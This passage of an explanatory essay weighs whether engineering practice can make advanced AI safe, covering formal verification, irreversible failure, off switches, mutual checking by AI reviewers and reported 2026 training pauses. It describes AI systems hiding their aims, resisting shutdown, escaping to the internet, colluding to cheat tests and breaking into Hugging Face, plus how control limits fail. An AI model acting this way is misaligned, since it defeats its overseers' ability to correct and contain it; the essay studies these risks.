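Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such guarantees to the effects of AI on the world outside the computer. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. If the verifier cannot produce a full proof, it may instead calculate an upper limit on the probability of harm.

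The proposal is compatible with Rice's theorem, because the verifier can reject any system it cannot prove safe. The verifier can sometimes check the AI's output instead of analyzing the AI itself. For example, an AI might design a drone's control program and supply a proof that the drone will stay within a safe area. A small, simple program could check that proof, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to make proofs easier to produce, which could avoid much of the work that seL4's developers had to do.

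The main objection is that the real world may be too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1−ε)^n. If ε is 1 in 100,000, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over 10,000 steps but less than 0.01 per cent over a million. Even a very accurate model may therefore guarantee little about an AI that acts for a long time, although the true risk may be much lower than the maximum this formula gives.

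Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But an attacker needs to predict only that one plan will work, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people cannot inspect. They acknowledge that a model of human behaviour might not be both accurate and understandable, and suggest that the verifier should instead allow for a range of things people might do. This makes the guarantee more trustworthy, but the verifier may then reject useful actions because someone could conceivably react badly to them.

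The strongest reply in defense of formal proof is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so other engineers can check them for mistakes. They might have noticed, for instance, that the specification for Ariane 5's reference units left out the rocket's trajectory. With that omission, even a flawless proof that the units met their specification would not have saved the rocket.

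Engineers already write formal specifications for tasks such as preventing robots from colliding. Writing one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Guaranteed safe AI is therefore most promising for systems with a limited job and a well-understood environment.

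## Whether engineers can succeed when the first serious failure cannot be repaired

When engineers can't prove that a system is safe, they usually test it, put it to use and correct what goes wrong. This works only if people survive the failures and can still change the system afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two early researchers on the dangers of advanced AI, argue that neither condition will hold for superintelligence, which they define as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) concludes that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds such a system with anything like current methods.

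Part of their case is that training gives AI systems goals nobody intended. The engineering part is that developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist being changed, and the alignment then has to hold once it has that power. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the book's online supplement, calls this the fundamental difficulty of the field.

### Irreversible failure and unrealistic tests

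The argument depends on two premises that are easy to confuse: the first serious failure would be irreversible, and no earlier test can reproduce the conditions in which it would happen.

Engineers can manage irreversible failures or unrealistic tests if they face only one of these problems. A skydiver with a faulty parachute can't try again, but the manufacturer can first drop thousands of parachutes with dummies from the same height. A shop can't fully rehearse its website's first Christmas rush, but if the site crashes, staff can repair it and the shop loses only a day's sales. When engineers face both problems, they need a theory good enough to predict what will happen in conditions they have never observed.

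Failure would be irreversible only if an AI could defeat every attempt to stop it. In his review of the book, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler gives the example of a system that escapes from its developer's computers and spreads across the internet, so that nobody can unplug it. He adds that the journalist Timothy B. Lee also expects an AI to escape like this at some point, but doubts that it could cause human extinction. So people who agree that an AI might get out of control can still disagree about whether humanity would recover.

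Yudkowsky and Soares argue that tests would be unrealistic, and compare them to testing whether a colleague, Bob, would make a good dictator. Making Bob the mock dictator of a small town reveals little, because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job. An AI too weak to seize power is in a similar position. Researchers could trick it into believing it had a chance to take over, but an AI that falls for a fake weapon differs from one that has built a real weapon and understands it in detail.

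Some AIs might behave well whether or not they could win, so this doesn't show that a well-behaved AI will turn on people once it can. But engineers can't use good behaviour in the test to tell these AIs from ones that behave well only because they are weak. The premise about testing is therefore the more secure of the two, since it requires only that power might change how an AI acts.

### Space probes, reactors and computer security

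Engineers can't reach a space probe after launch, and space always differs somewhat from the laboratory. Soares pointed out in a 2017 talk, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, that they can send a probe new software only if its antenna, its receiver and the code that installs updates still work. Developers can likewise retrain an AI only as long as it doesn't prevent them. But as Adler notes, a space agency that crashes a probe on Mars can try again after a few years, for hundreds of millions of dollars. If each landing had a 50 per cent chance of success, three attempts would give the agency an 88 per cent chance of landing at least once, whereas humanity would get only one attempt with AI if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

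Soares also compared rockets with aeroplanes. Both depend on aerodynamics and materials, but a rocket is much more likely to explode than a plane is to crash, because rockets are under greater stress and a small defect is more likely to destroy them. He expects general AI to be harder to make safe than narrow AI for the same reason. If he is right, LeCun's comparison with turbojets understates the difficulty of making general AI safe.

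The comparison with nuclear reactors draws on the Chernobyl accident. According to *IABIED Book Review*, a summary of their book and its critics' arguments, Yudkowsky and Soares identify four difficulties that reactors share with advanced AI. Events happen too fast for people to respond, the margin for error is narrow, the process can amplify itself, and the system is complicated enough to behave unexpectedly.

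The narrow margin comes from the way a chain reaction grows. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. If each split causes exactly one more on average, the reaction is steady. At an average of 0.99, the reaction falls to 37 per cent of its original strength after 100 rounds. At 1.01, it grows to 2.7 times its original strength after 100 rounds and about 21,000 times after 1,000.

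AI might amplify itself in a similar way if it helped design a better AI, which then designed an even better one. It might also act too quickly for people to supervise. *The Problem*, an essay on the same dangers, says that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. This exaggerates the practical difference, because an AI that needs the result of a laboratory experiment has to wait for it, as a person does.

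AI is harder than nuclear engineering in one respect. Physicists know exactly when a chain reaction will start to grow out of control, but Adler points out that nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI. However, Boaz Barak objects in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents with reactors and spacecraft but never mention the ones that worked. Their examples therefore don't show how often such engineering fails.

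Computer security is difficult because an intelligent opponent looks for mistakes. Soares describes a program with a dozen flaws, none of them serious in ordinary use. An attacker may find all twelve and deliberately combine them to break in, much as OpenAI's agents combined security flaws to break into Hugging Face. If ordinary use triggered each flaw independently in one of every 1,000 runs, all twelve would occur together in one of every 10^36 runs, so testers would never see that combination.

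Soares argues that any system that searches widely for ways to achieve a goal will find some that its designers never considered. In one experiment, researchers used a simple program to evolve a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The program instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up such a signal from nearby equipment. Soares doesn't recommend trying to outwit a hostile superintelligence, which he calls a losing game.

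Some critics reply that neural networks tolerate faults much better than rockets or secure software. *IABIED Book Review* reports their point that engineers can often swap neighbouring layers of a model with little loss of performance, whereas swapping a rocket's fuel tank with a fin would destroy the rocket. Larger models are also often more robust, while larger machines usually have more ways to fail. This is good evidence that trained models tolerate random damage, but weaker evidence that they resist deliberate attacks, because users can still trick them into breaking their rules with the right wording.

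### Achiam and Byrnes on ordinary safety practice

Joshua Achiam takes the danger of human extinction seriously but thinks ordinary safety engineering can prevent it. In 2021 he called wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that otherwise very smart people had made. A year later he called for a written specification, which he imagined as hundreds of pages describing how an AI should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable.

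Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes these remarks and replies to them in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. At the time, Achiam was OpenAI's head of mission alignment. Byrnes had worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021, where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles. He did not do such work himself, but he learned how they went about it. By his account, they relied on the following:

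1. They knew exactly what the device had to do in every situation that mattered.
2. They knew the conditions in which it had to work, including temperatures, vibrations and deliberate attacks.
3. They had models that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts and allowed for parts that failed.
4. They checked these models against simulations and physical tests that produced many measurements, not just a pass or a fail.

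They also assembled everything with great care, and their organisations investigated near misses as well as failures.

Engineers can learn more by testing a model's predictions than by only counting failures, which takes thousands of trials to demonstrate even modest reliability. If a model predicts the temperature at 200 points on an instrument, and all 200 measurements from one run in a heated chamber match, engineers have some reason to trust its predictions for slightly hotter conditions. A single mismatch can reveal something the model has left out.

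Byrnes's colleagues used these methods on a sensor and electronics package for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the corona, the sun's outer atmosphere. They could expose parts to heat and radiation on Earth, but they couldn't test the package in the corona. The package worked on the first real attempt. Engineers can therefore succeed even when they cannot fully test a device or repair it afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but say such successes depend on a solid understanding that AI researchers lack.

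Even a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions. Newtonian mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it would fail if used to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. The corona was also an easier environment than the one an advanced AI would face, because the corona's heat doesn't depend on whether anyone is running a test.

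Byrnes thinks Achiam's approach fails at the first requirement. He imagines an AI that makes $250 billion the way Jeff Bezos did, by founding an innovative company, but runs the company without human help. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody knew how to run a modern cloud computing business because the idea didn't exist, so no specification could have told him what to do. The AI would be valuable because it would find opportunities that nobody had thought of.

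Yet Byrnes thinks the methods of high-reliability engineering are the minimum needed for a task that has to succeed the first time, and he hopes someone will find a way to apply them to AI. He suggests a specification would have to describe an AI's motives or disposition rather than its individual actions, but admits he doesn't know how to write or test one. He also doubts that AI companies have the ability, culture, time or, in most cases, the desire to do such rigorous work.

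Achiam's proposal suits present products better than Byrnes allows. A commenter on Byrnes's essay says that much of the safety work on systems like ChatGPT is specifying how they should respond to requests such as those for medical advice or bioweapon instructions. A long specification also helps with an agent that runs one warehouse or checks one company's invoices, because its owner can say what counts as success. Byrnes's objection is strongest for AI that chooses its own projects. He expects developers to build it anyway because the economic incentive is enormous.

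Another commenter proposed that engineers aim for 99.99 per cent reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track at less than 10 km/h, then driving it fast in cold rain. He argues that the world in which an autonomous AI runs companies for years will differ greatly from any place where developers can safely test it, a problem called distribution shift.

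### Specifying only what must not happen

One reply to Byrnes is that developers only have to specify what an AI running a company must not do, not how it should run the company. Hazard analysis, such as Leveson's STPA method, likewise starts from the losses to be prevented. A commenter on Byrnes's essay gives the example of a device that lightning must never strike. Its designers can treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a state to prevent, without describing everything else the device does.

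Byrnes answers that a list of prohibitions would not help. An AI that obeys only the letter of the rules will find loopholes however long the list is, while one that reliably obeys their spirit would need only a single rule against doing bad things. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI will obey the spirit of its rules, and Byrnes thinks 300 pages of rules would make this no easier.

This is a good objection to rules that an AI must interpret and follow, but engineers can also impose limits that don't depend on the AI's obedience. Suppose they want to prevent an AI from copying itself to outside computers, and a copy takes up one terabyte. If the data centre's hardware can send out no more than one megabyte per second, a full copy would take more than 11 days, which gives staff time to notice. Another commenter suggests limits on computing power and electricity, along with a power switch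 that isn't connected to any network.

Such limits work only against dangers that engineers have foreseen, and staff have to notice a problem before they can switch the AI off. The AI may also have a reason to stop them. Soares describes an AI whose score depends on filling a cauldron with water. Being switched off would lower its score, so it would benefit from preventing that. Its designers could give it the same expected score whether or not someone pressed the off button. The AI would then have no reason to resist being switched off, but it would also have no reason to keep the button working, and might approve an update that removed the button's code.

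In 2017 Soares knew of no way to solve all these problems at once. His example is an AI that only tries to maximise a score, and a trained model may not behave like that. But the example still shows why an off switch should be a separate physical device, with no code that the AI can edit. Even then, the AI might persuade someone not to use the switch.

### Learning from smaller failures

Barak thinks Yudkowsky and Soares draw too sharp a line between the periods before and after superintelligence. AI capabilities have grown continuously, and different skills pass the human level at different times. He expects people to see many increasingly severe accidents before any AI could kill everyone, and to use each generation of AI for defence and safety research. If humanity still fails, he thinks it will be because it missed many chances to succeed.

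To give no warning, an AI would have to hide its aims almost perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. If it hid them 99.9 per cent of the time, it would still have a 63 per cent chance of revealing them at least once in 1,000 opportunities, although the warning would help only if someone recognised it.

A commenter on Barak's essay replies that even if progress is gradual, people will at some point go from failures they can learn from to failures that kill them, and methods that worked before that point will still have to work after it. Byrnes makes a similar point with the example of a nuclear weapon that might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a weapon with a tenth of its yield, then one with a fifth, wouldn't make the full-sized weapon safe.

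Small tests can still help if something measurable changes before the disaster. If physicists know what temperature would ignite the atmosphere and how temperature rises with yield, they can learn from a few small explosions when to stop. Barak is in effect counting on such measurements being possible for AI, because he expects a tendency to deceive to show up and grow over several generations of models.

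Another commenter describes a case in which this bet would fail. AIs might learn to hide their aims reliably long before they are able to take over. Researchers could then study dishonest AIs only at lower levels of ability, and those they caught would differ from the dangerous ones in being bad at hiding. If the AIs also cooperated across generations, a weaker one might wait for a stronger one to act. Barak thinks this unlikely, partly because an AI would have to care mainly about taking over and identify with its successors.

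People may also see a warning and fail to understand it. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another page of the book's supplement, discusses the *Titan*, a tourist submersible that imploded in June 2023 on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing everyone aboard. Its owner, OceanGate, had fitted sensors to measure strain in the carbon-fibre hull. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the sensors recorded a permanent change, but nobody at the company treated it as an emergency. A few more deep dives succeeded before the hull failed.

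Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that warnings are of little use without a theory that explains them. But OceanGate also ignored people who understood the danger. In January 2018 its director of marine operations warned that repeated pressure could damage the hull and that monitoring was not enough, and the company fired him. The accident was therefore as much a failure to heed warnings, like Challenger, as a failure of theory. The Hugging Face break-in supports both sides. It exposed dangerous behaviour while the damage was limited, as Barak would expect, but OpenAI's staff had found agents exchanging messages two weeks earlier and let the test continue.

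Developers might also cross the gap in stages. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes that they first build AI agents comparable to the most trustworthy and competent people, then have them solve the remaining problems of aligning superintelligence. Adler objects that any scheme for gaining extra chances has to work the first time it matters, though he suspects that some such scheme could make failure less likely. Staging helps if developers can check the human-level agents more easily than the superintelligence, but they would still have to make sure that these agents were not hiding their aims.

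These replies don't remove the danger, but they weaken the claim that failure is almost certain. A commenter on *contra collier on iabied*, an essay defending the book, finds the case for disaster perhaps plausible if AI progresses gradually, but sees no argument that disaster would then be certain. A December 2025 review in Lawfare likewise treats what will happen before the first superhuman AI as an open question. The Parker instrument shows that a first attempt can succeed, but nobody has measured how far present knowledge of AI falls short of what a first attempt would need.

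### Using many imperfect systems to check one another

A data centre would probably run many AI agents rather than a single one. One commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that if 99.9 per cent of the agents were aligned, safety would resemble the familiar problem of building reliable institutions from unreliable people. According to Soares, NASA has applied this idea to software by having programs from three independent teams vote.

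Suppose three AI reviewers each wrongly approve 1 per cent of dangerous actions, and an action needs two approvals. If their mistakes are independent, about one dangerous action in 3,400 gets through. If the reviewers are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, one in 100 gets through, the same as with a single reviewer. AI reviewers might also cooperate against the people relying on them, much as the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together to cheat on their test.

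Yudkowsky and Soares add that a plan for superintelligences to police each other would also have to work the first time, and that nobody knows how to make any of them care about people. This is a strong objection if all the superintelligences are misaligned. If most are aligned, the plan needs only enough of them to report the misaligned ones, and developers can rehearse it with weaker systems by planting a few agents trained to misbehave. Such rehearsals would still leave some uncertainty about agents that are better at hiding their misbehavior.

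### Whether safety measures could make the outcome worse

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that a working safety measure may do harm by letting an AI become more powerful before it fails, though most people on both sides assume that such a measure does some good. They present this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a hard-to-believe conclusion.

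They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones. It would be kinder to refuse. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
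2. The more powerful we expect an AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect it to have reached by then.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Suppose that an AI's power, and the damage it would do by failing, double every year. If a safety measure delays the first failure from the third year to the sixth, the damage is eight times as great. Not every precaution has this effect. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

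Cappelen and colleagues consider several ways to avoid the conclusion:

| Response | Why safety measures might still help | The philosophers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Safety may improve faster than danger grows | People and equipment can be only so reliable, and near-perfect safety is extremely hard to achieve |
| Mitigation | Other measures can limit the damage when a failure comes | These measures depend on the same fallible people, and damage is harder to undo than to cause |
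| Learning from failure | A more serious first failure teaches people more | The argument applies again to each later attempt |
| Net benefit | AI may do enough good to outweigh a catastrophe | Nobody can predict this, and AI could do equally great harm |
| Point of no return | If catastrophe is coming anyway, preventing smaller disasters still saves lives | Nobody can be sure it is coming, and apparent safety may attract money that brings it sooner |

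They compare achieving near-perfect safety to hitting an ever smaller bullseye, whereas causing damage requires no such precision. Using AI to improve safety might not be enough. If its abilities to protect and to harm grew together, even a brief period in which its ability to harm was greater could be disastrous, and would be worse the later it came.

Mitigation can also increase the average damage from a failure if it makes the timing less predictable. Suppose the damage a failure would do starts at 1 unit and doubles every year. A failure after exactly five years does 32 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come after three years or after seven, the average delay is still five years, but the average damage is 68 units, because the earlier failure does 8 units and the later one does 128.

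The weakest premise is that failure is certain. An imperfect system may never fail if its risk falls fast enough. With a constant 10 per cent risk each year, the chance of avoiding failure for 50 years is only about 0.5 per cent. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, the chance of never failing is about 81 per cent. The philosophers would reply that human fallibility prevents the risk from falling forever. But even if it stopped falling at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of failure would not reach 50 per cent for almost 500 years.

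Their answer to the point-of-no-return response also casts doubt on this premise. They say we can't be sure that AI will cause a final catastrophe, since a superintelligence might ignore us. The two claims don't contradict each other, because a failure that kills 10,000 people is much smaller than the end of humanity. But it is hard to see why we should be certain of the smaller event when so much about advanced AI is unknown.

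Even if failure is not certain, some safety measures may not be worthwhile. A measure that halves the chance of failure but makes the failure three times as bad increases the expected harm by 50%. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that if damage has an upper limit, such as the death of everyone, their argument applies only until an AI is powerful enough to reach that limit.

The premise that safety measures increase the damage by delaying the first failure also leaves out what happens after that failure. If developers carry on after an early disaster, a later and more powerful system can still fail, so allowing the early disaster may only add to the deaths. The philosophers illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to attack a village, a town and a city. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, because the terrorist then starts with the town, but still saves 2,000 lives. Letting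 an AI fail early makes sense only if the failure would make people stop or become much more careful.

The argument is most useful for distinguishing between kinds of safety measures. If training an AI to behave well in ordinary use encourages a company to give it more power than anyone can control, the training is like chalk that improves a climber's grip but encourages her to climb higher. A physical limit on what the AI can reach is more like a mat at the foot of the cliff, because it reduces the harm when something goes wrong. Cappelen and colleagues concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit the harm they cause, as handles on the rock would help the climber hold on and slow her fall if she slipped.

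Someone who was certain that an AI system would fail beyond repair could also persuade its developers to stop building it. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. Adler writes that Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that restricts research on superintelligence until people know how to control what such systems pursue.

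## Whether steady progress can be assumed

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty because they expect AI's capabilities to outrun people's ability to control them. Whether that happens depends on how fast each advances, and people on both sides often assume steady progress when it supports their case. Some risk assessments predict when AI will become dangerous by extending a rising trend in capability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam cites influential forecasts that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that take a person years. Optimists make a similar assumption about safety when they expect engineers to correct faults at least as fast as new capabilities create dangers.

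Anyone who assumes steady progress in either capability or safety, but obstacles in the other, has largely decided the outcome in advance. Disaster looks likely if capability arrives on schedule while safety research keeps running into difficulties, and unlikely if safety arrives on schedule while capability stalls. The claim that a superintelligence's first serious failure would be irreversible doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives, but any claim about how much time is left does.

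People also use "steady progress" to mean different things. It can mean that a measurement rises at about the same rate for years, that each year of work brings a product closer to release by about the same amount, or that nothing forces developers to stop, withdraw a product or redo earlier work. Often one of these is true and another is not. For example, the record for the longest bridge span can keep rising for a century while some bridges collapse, and a driverless car can improve every month for ten years before any company can sell rides in it.

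### Bridges that fell after a run of successes

Henry Petroski, a civil engineer and historian at Duke University, argued that long success in engineering tends to end in failure. He built on a 1977 doctoral thesis by Paul Sibly, who studied four types of large metal bridge that had ended in dramatic collapses. Petroski describes them in American Scientist (2004):

| Collapse | Earlier success | What went wrong |
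|---|---|---|
| Dee, Britain, 1847 | An inspector approved the bridge because many like it seemed to work | Leading engineers misunderstood how its iron girders behaved |
| Tay, Scotland, 1879 | No single span was longer than engineers of the time had built before | The designer allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that was possible that night |
| Quebec, Canada, 1907 | The Forth Bridge had made this type popular around the world | The design was disorganised and took too little account of the bridge's record size |
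| Tacoma Narrows, United States, 1940 | Suspension bridges had become steadily more slender | Designers ignored an aerodynamic effect, and a 42 mph wind destroyed the bridge |

Sibly and his supervisor, A. C. Walker, blamed the failures on "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", not on neglect of the accepted rules for making a bridge strong enough. An effect too small to matter in earlier bridges became decisive in a longer or lighter one. By then engineers had forgotten the basis of their methods and where those methods stopped being valid, so a slightly complacent designer extended them too far. Petroski also thought failures seemed inevitable after prolonged success, because success encourages lower safety margins, according to Novel Investor's notes on his book *To Engineer is Human*.

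The first four collapses came 32, 28 and 33 years apart, and bridges in Wales and Australia fell during construction 30 years later, in 1970. If such failures happened at random, averaging one every 31 years, the chance of four gaps in a row between 28 and 33 years would be roughly one in 75,000. But Sibly had selected bridge types that ended in collapse, and the series leaves out other collapses. Petroski himself mentions earlier suspension bridges that fell under marching soldiers or in high winds. Sibly and Walker admitted that the interval might be a coincidence, but wondered whether each generation of engineers failed to pass on what it knew.

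The pattern has also done poorly as a forecast. In 1993 Petroski predicted that cable-stayed bridges were the most likely type to suffer a major failure around 2000, but when he returned to the subject in 2004, no completed one had collapsed catastrophically. He suggested that London's Millennium Bridge might count, which closed three days after opening in June 2000 because it swayed sideways under pedestrians. Its designers had left the sideways force of pedestrians out of their calculations. When a bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that it might still fall within the range of his forecast. A forecast is very hard to prove wrong if a swaying footbridge or a collapse seven years late can satisfy it. Petroski expected the next test of the pattern around 2030.

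Petroski's explanation is more convincing than his timetable, because it doesn't depend on the 30-year gap. In an article published by AISC (2006), an American steel-construction institute, he writes that engineers first intended cable-stayed bridges to span no more than 1,200 feet. By the 1980s new spans exceeded 1,500 feet, and in the 1990s they approached 3,000. Many cables vibrated unexpectedly in wind and rain, and engineers added ties and shock absorbers case by case. Petroski worried that these repairs made builders confident they could control any new problem, although nobody fully understood the aerodynamics.

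AI developers could make the same mistake if they correct each kind of misbehaviour as it appears and take the result as evidence that their methods will work on the next, more powerful model. AISI did something similar when it gave its test agents internet access based on its judgement of earlier models. But the history of bridges also gives optimists some support, since collapses became far rarer even as spans grew. Engineers rebuilt the Tay Bridge more solidly and designed later truss bridges for much stronger winds. Some have even argued that preventing every collapse would waste money on needlessly heavy bridges. That argument assumes society can survive the failures, as it could with bridges.

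### Driverless cars and the cost of each nine

Forecasts of when driverless cars would arrive were too early, mainly because the last part of the work took so long. For example, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would have access to such cars within about five years, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

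Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described the long delay between self-driving demonstrations and products in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A truck drove itself in a demonstration at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. Around 2014, a friend at what became Waymo took Karpathy on a faultless ride around Palo Alto, and he thought a product was very close. Waymo took about another decade to build a large service. His ride was weak evidence of reliability, because a car that failed on half its trips would still give half its passengers a perfect ride.

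Karpathy calls what followed a "march of nines". A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 per cent of the time has two, and one that works 99.9 per cent of the time has three. He claims that each further nine takes about as much work as the last. If so, the failure rate after k equal stages of work is 10^(−k). He recalls that Tesla gained two or perhaps three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, going from 90 to 99.9999 per cent would take about 8 to 12.5 years.

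This is a claim that progress is steady, though it may not look steady from outside. The second nine raises the success rate by nine percentage points, the third by only 0.9 and the fourth by 0.09, while the failure rate falls tenfold at each stage. Someone who watches only the success rate would conclude that the work had almost stopped, and may give up too early. Watching the failure rate makes the steady progress visible, but an observer may then forget how many stages remain.

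The evidence that each further nine of reliability takes equal effort is one engineer's rough recollection, and some of what we know about testing suggests that the effort grows. Each further nine takes about ten times as many trials to demonstrate, so even if building each one takes the same effort, proving it takes much more. The six programs that Butler and Finelli examined also suggest that the last faults take far longer to find than the first.

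Patel objected that AI agents may not need another decade of such work. Much of the delay with driverless cars came from teaching them to recognise their surroundings, and today's general models have a good deal of common sense. Moving an agent into a new kind of office work might therefore be more like moving a working driverless car to a new city. Another copy of a model also costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed that software is far easier to change and spread than anything physical, but he doubted that general models remove the need to work through the gaps one at a time.

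He also thinks serious software has the same problem as driving, because one error can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel said human drivers make a mistake about every seven years. A thousand copies of an agent, each working at a driver's pace, would do seven years of work in less than three days. An agent as careful as a good driver could therefore still cause serious errors every week if a company used it widely.

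The comparison with cars is strongest for work in which one mistake can do great damage and nobody checks the result. In October 2025, Karpathy estimated that agents would take about a decade to become as useful as an employee or intern. He called this an intuition based on some 15 years of watching AI forecasts turn out wrong, so it is weaker evidence than his account of what happened at Tesla.

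### What the capability trends show

Measured AI capability has risen much more steadily than the histories of bridges and driverless cars would suggest. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, found that the length of tasks that AI agents can complete half the time had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. The best score on the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024.

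But the rate has changed, even though each chart looks smooth. Epoch's index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. METR's doubling time for the period since 2024 alone was 89 days, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. Over two years, the length of task grows 13-fold if it doubles every 196 days, 64-fold if it doubles every four months, and nearly 300-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Forecasters who all assume a steady trend can therefore disagree more than twentyfold about the length of task two years ahead.

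The newest evidence of a change in pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research.

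The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) adds METR's caution that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

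These measures mostly cover tasks that a program can mark. METR's November update added tasks that take more judgement, and models did much worse on them. Models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, but it is harder to train one to choose a promising research question when nobody will know for months whether the choice was good.

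Evidence from real work gives another reason for caution. Naam argues that the length of tasks AI completed with 80 per cent success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. This evidence is useful because it comes from people doing their jobs, but staff may have given agents messier work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. It also covers only four months at one company. Naam's evidence is consistent with the earlier finding that METR's 80 per cent horizons are much shorter than its 50 per cent horizons.

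The charts are good evidence that someone keeps setting records, but they can't show most setbacks, so a smooth line is weak evidence that nobody has had to stop. The line tracks the best score so far, so it never falls. If a developer withdraws a model or abandons a training run, the line stays level until another model beats the record. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers only public models, so it would miss a model that a company finishes and then withholds.

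METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. These three factors do not include a developer's own decision to wait until its systems are safer.

### The training pauses of 2026

Safety problems interrupted work at both OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026. OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*) and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety rules. The company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

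The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its test environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI repaired the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

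OpenAI also gave up GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI made the decision on 28 September because of concerns among its researchers. According to Reuters, in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This was a greater sacrifice than a pause in training, because OpenAI had already built the model. The decision also supports the optimists' premise that developers have reason to hold back a product that isn't dependable.

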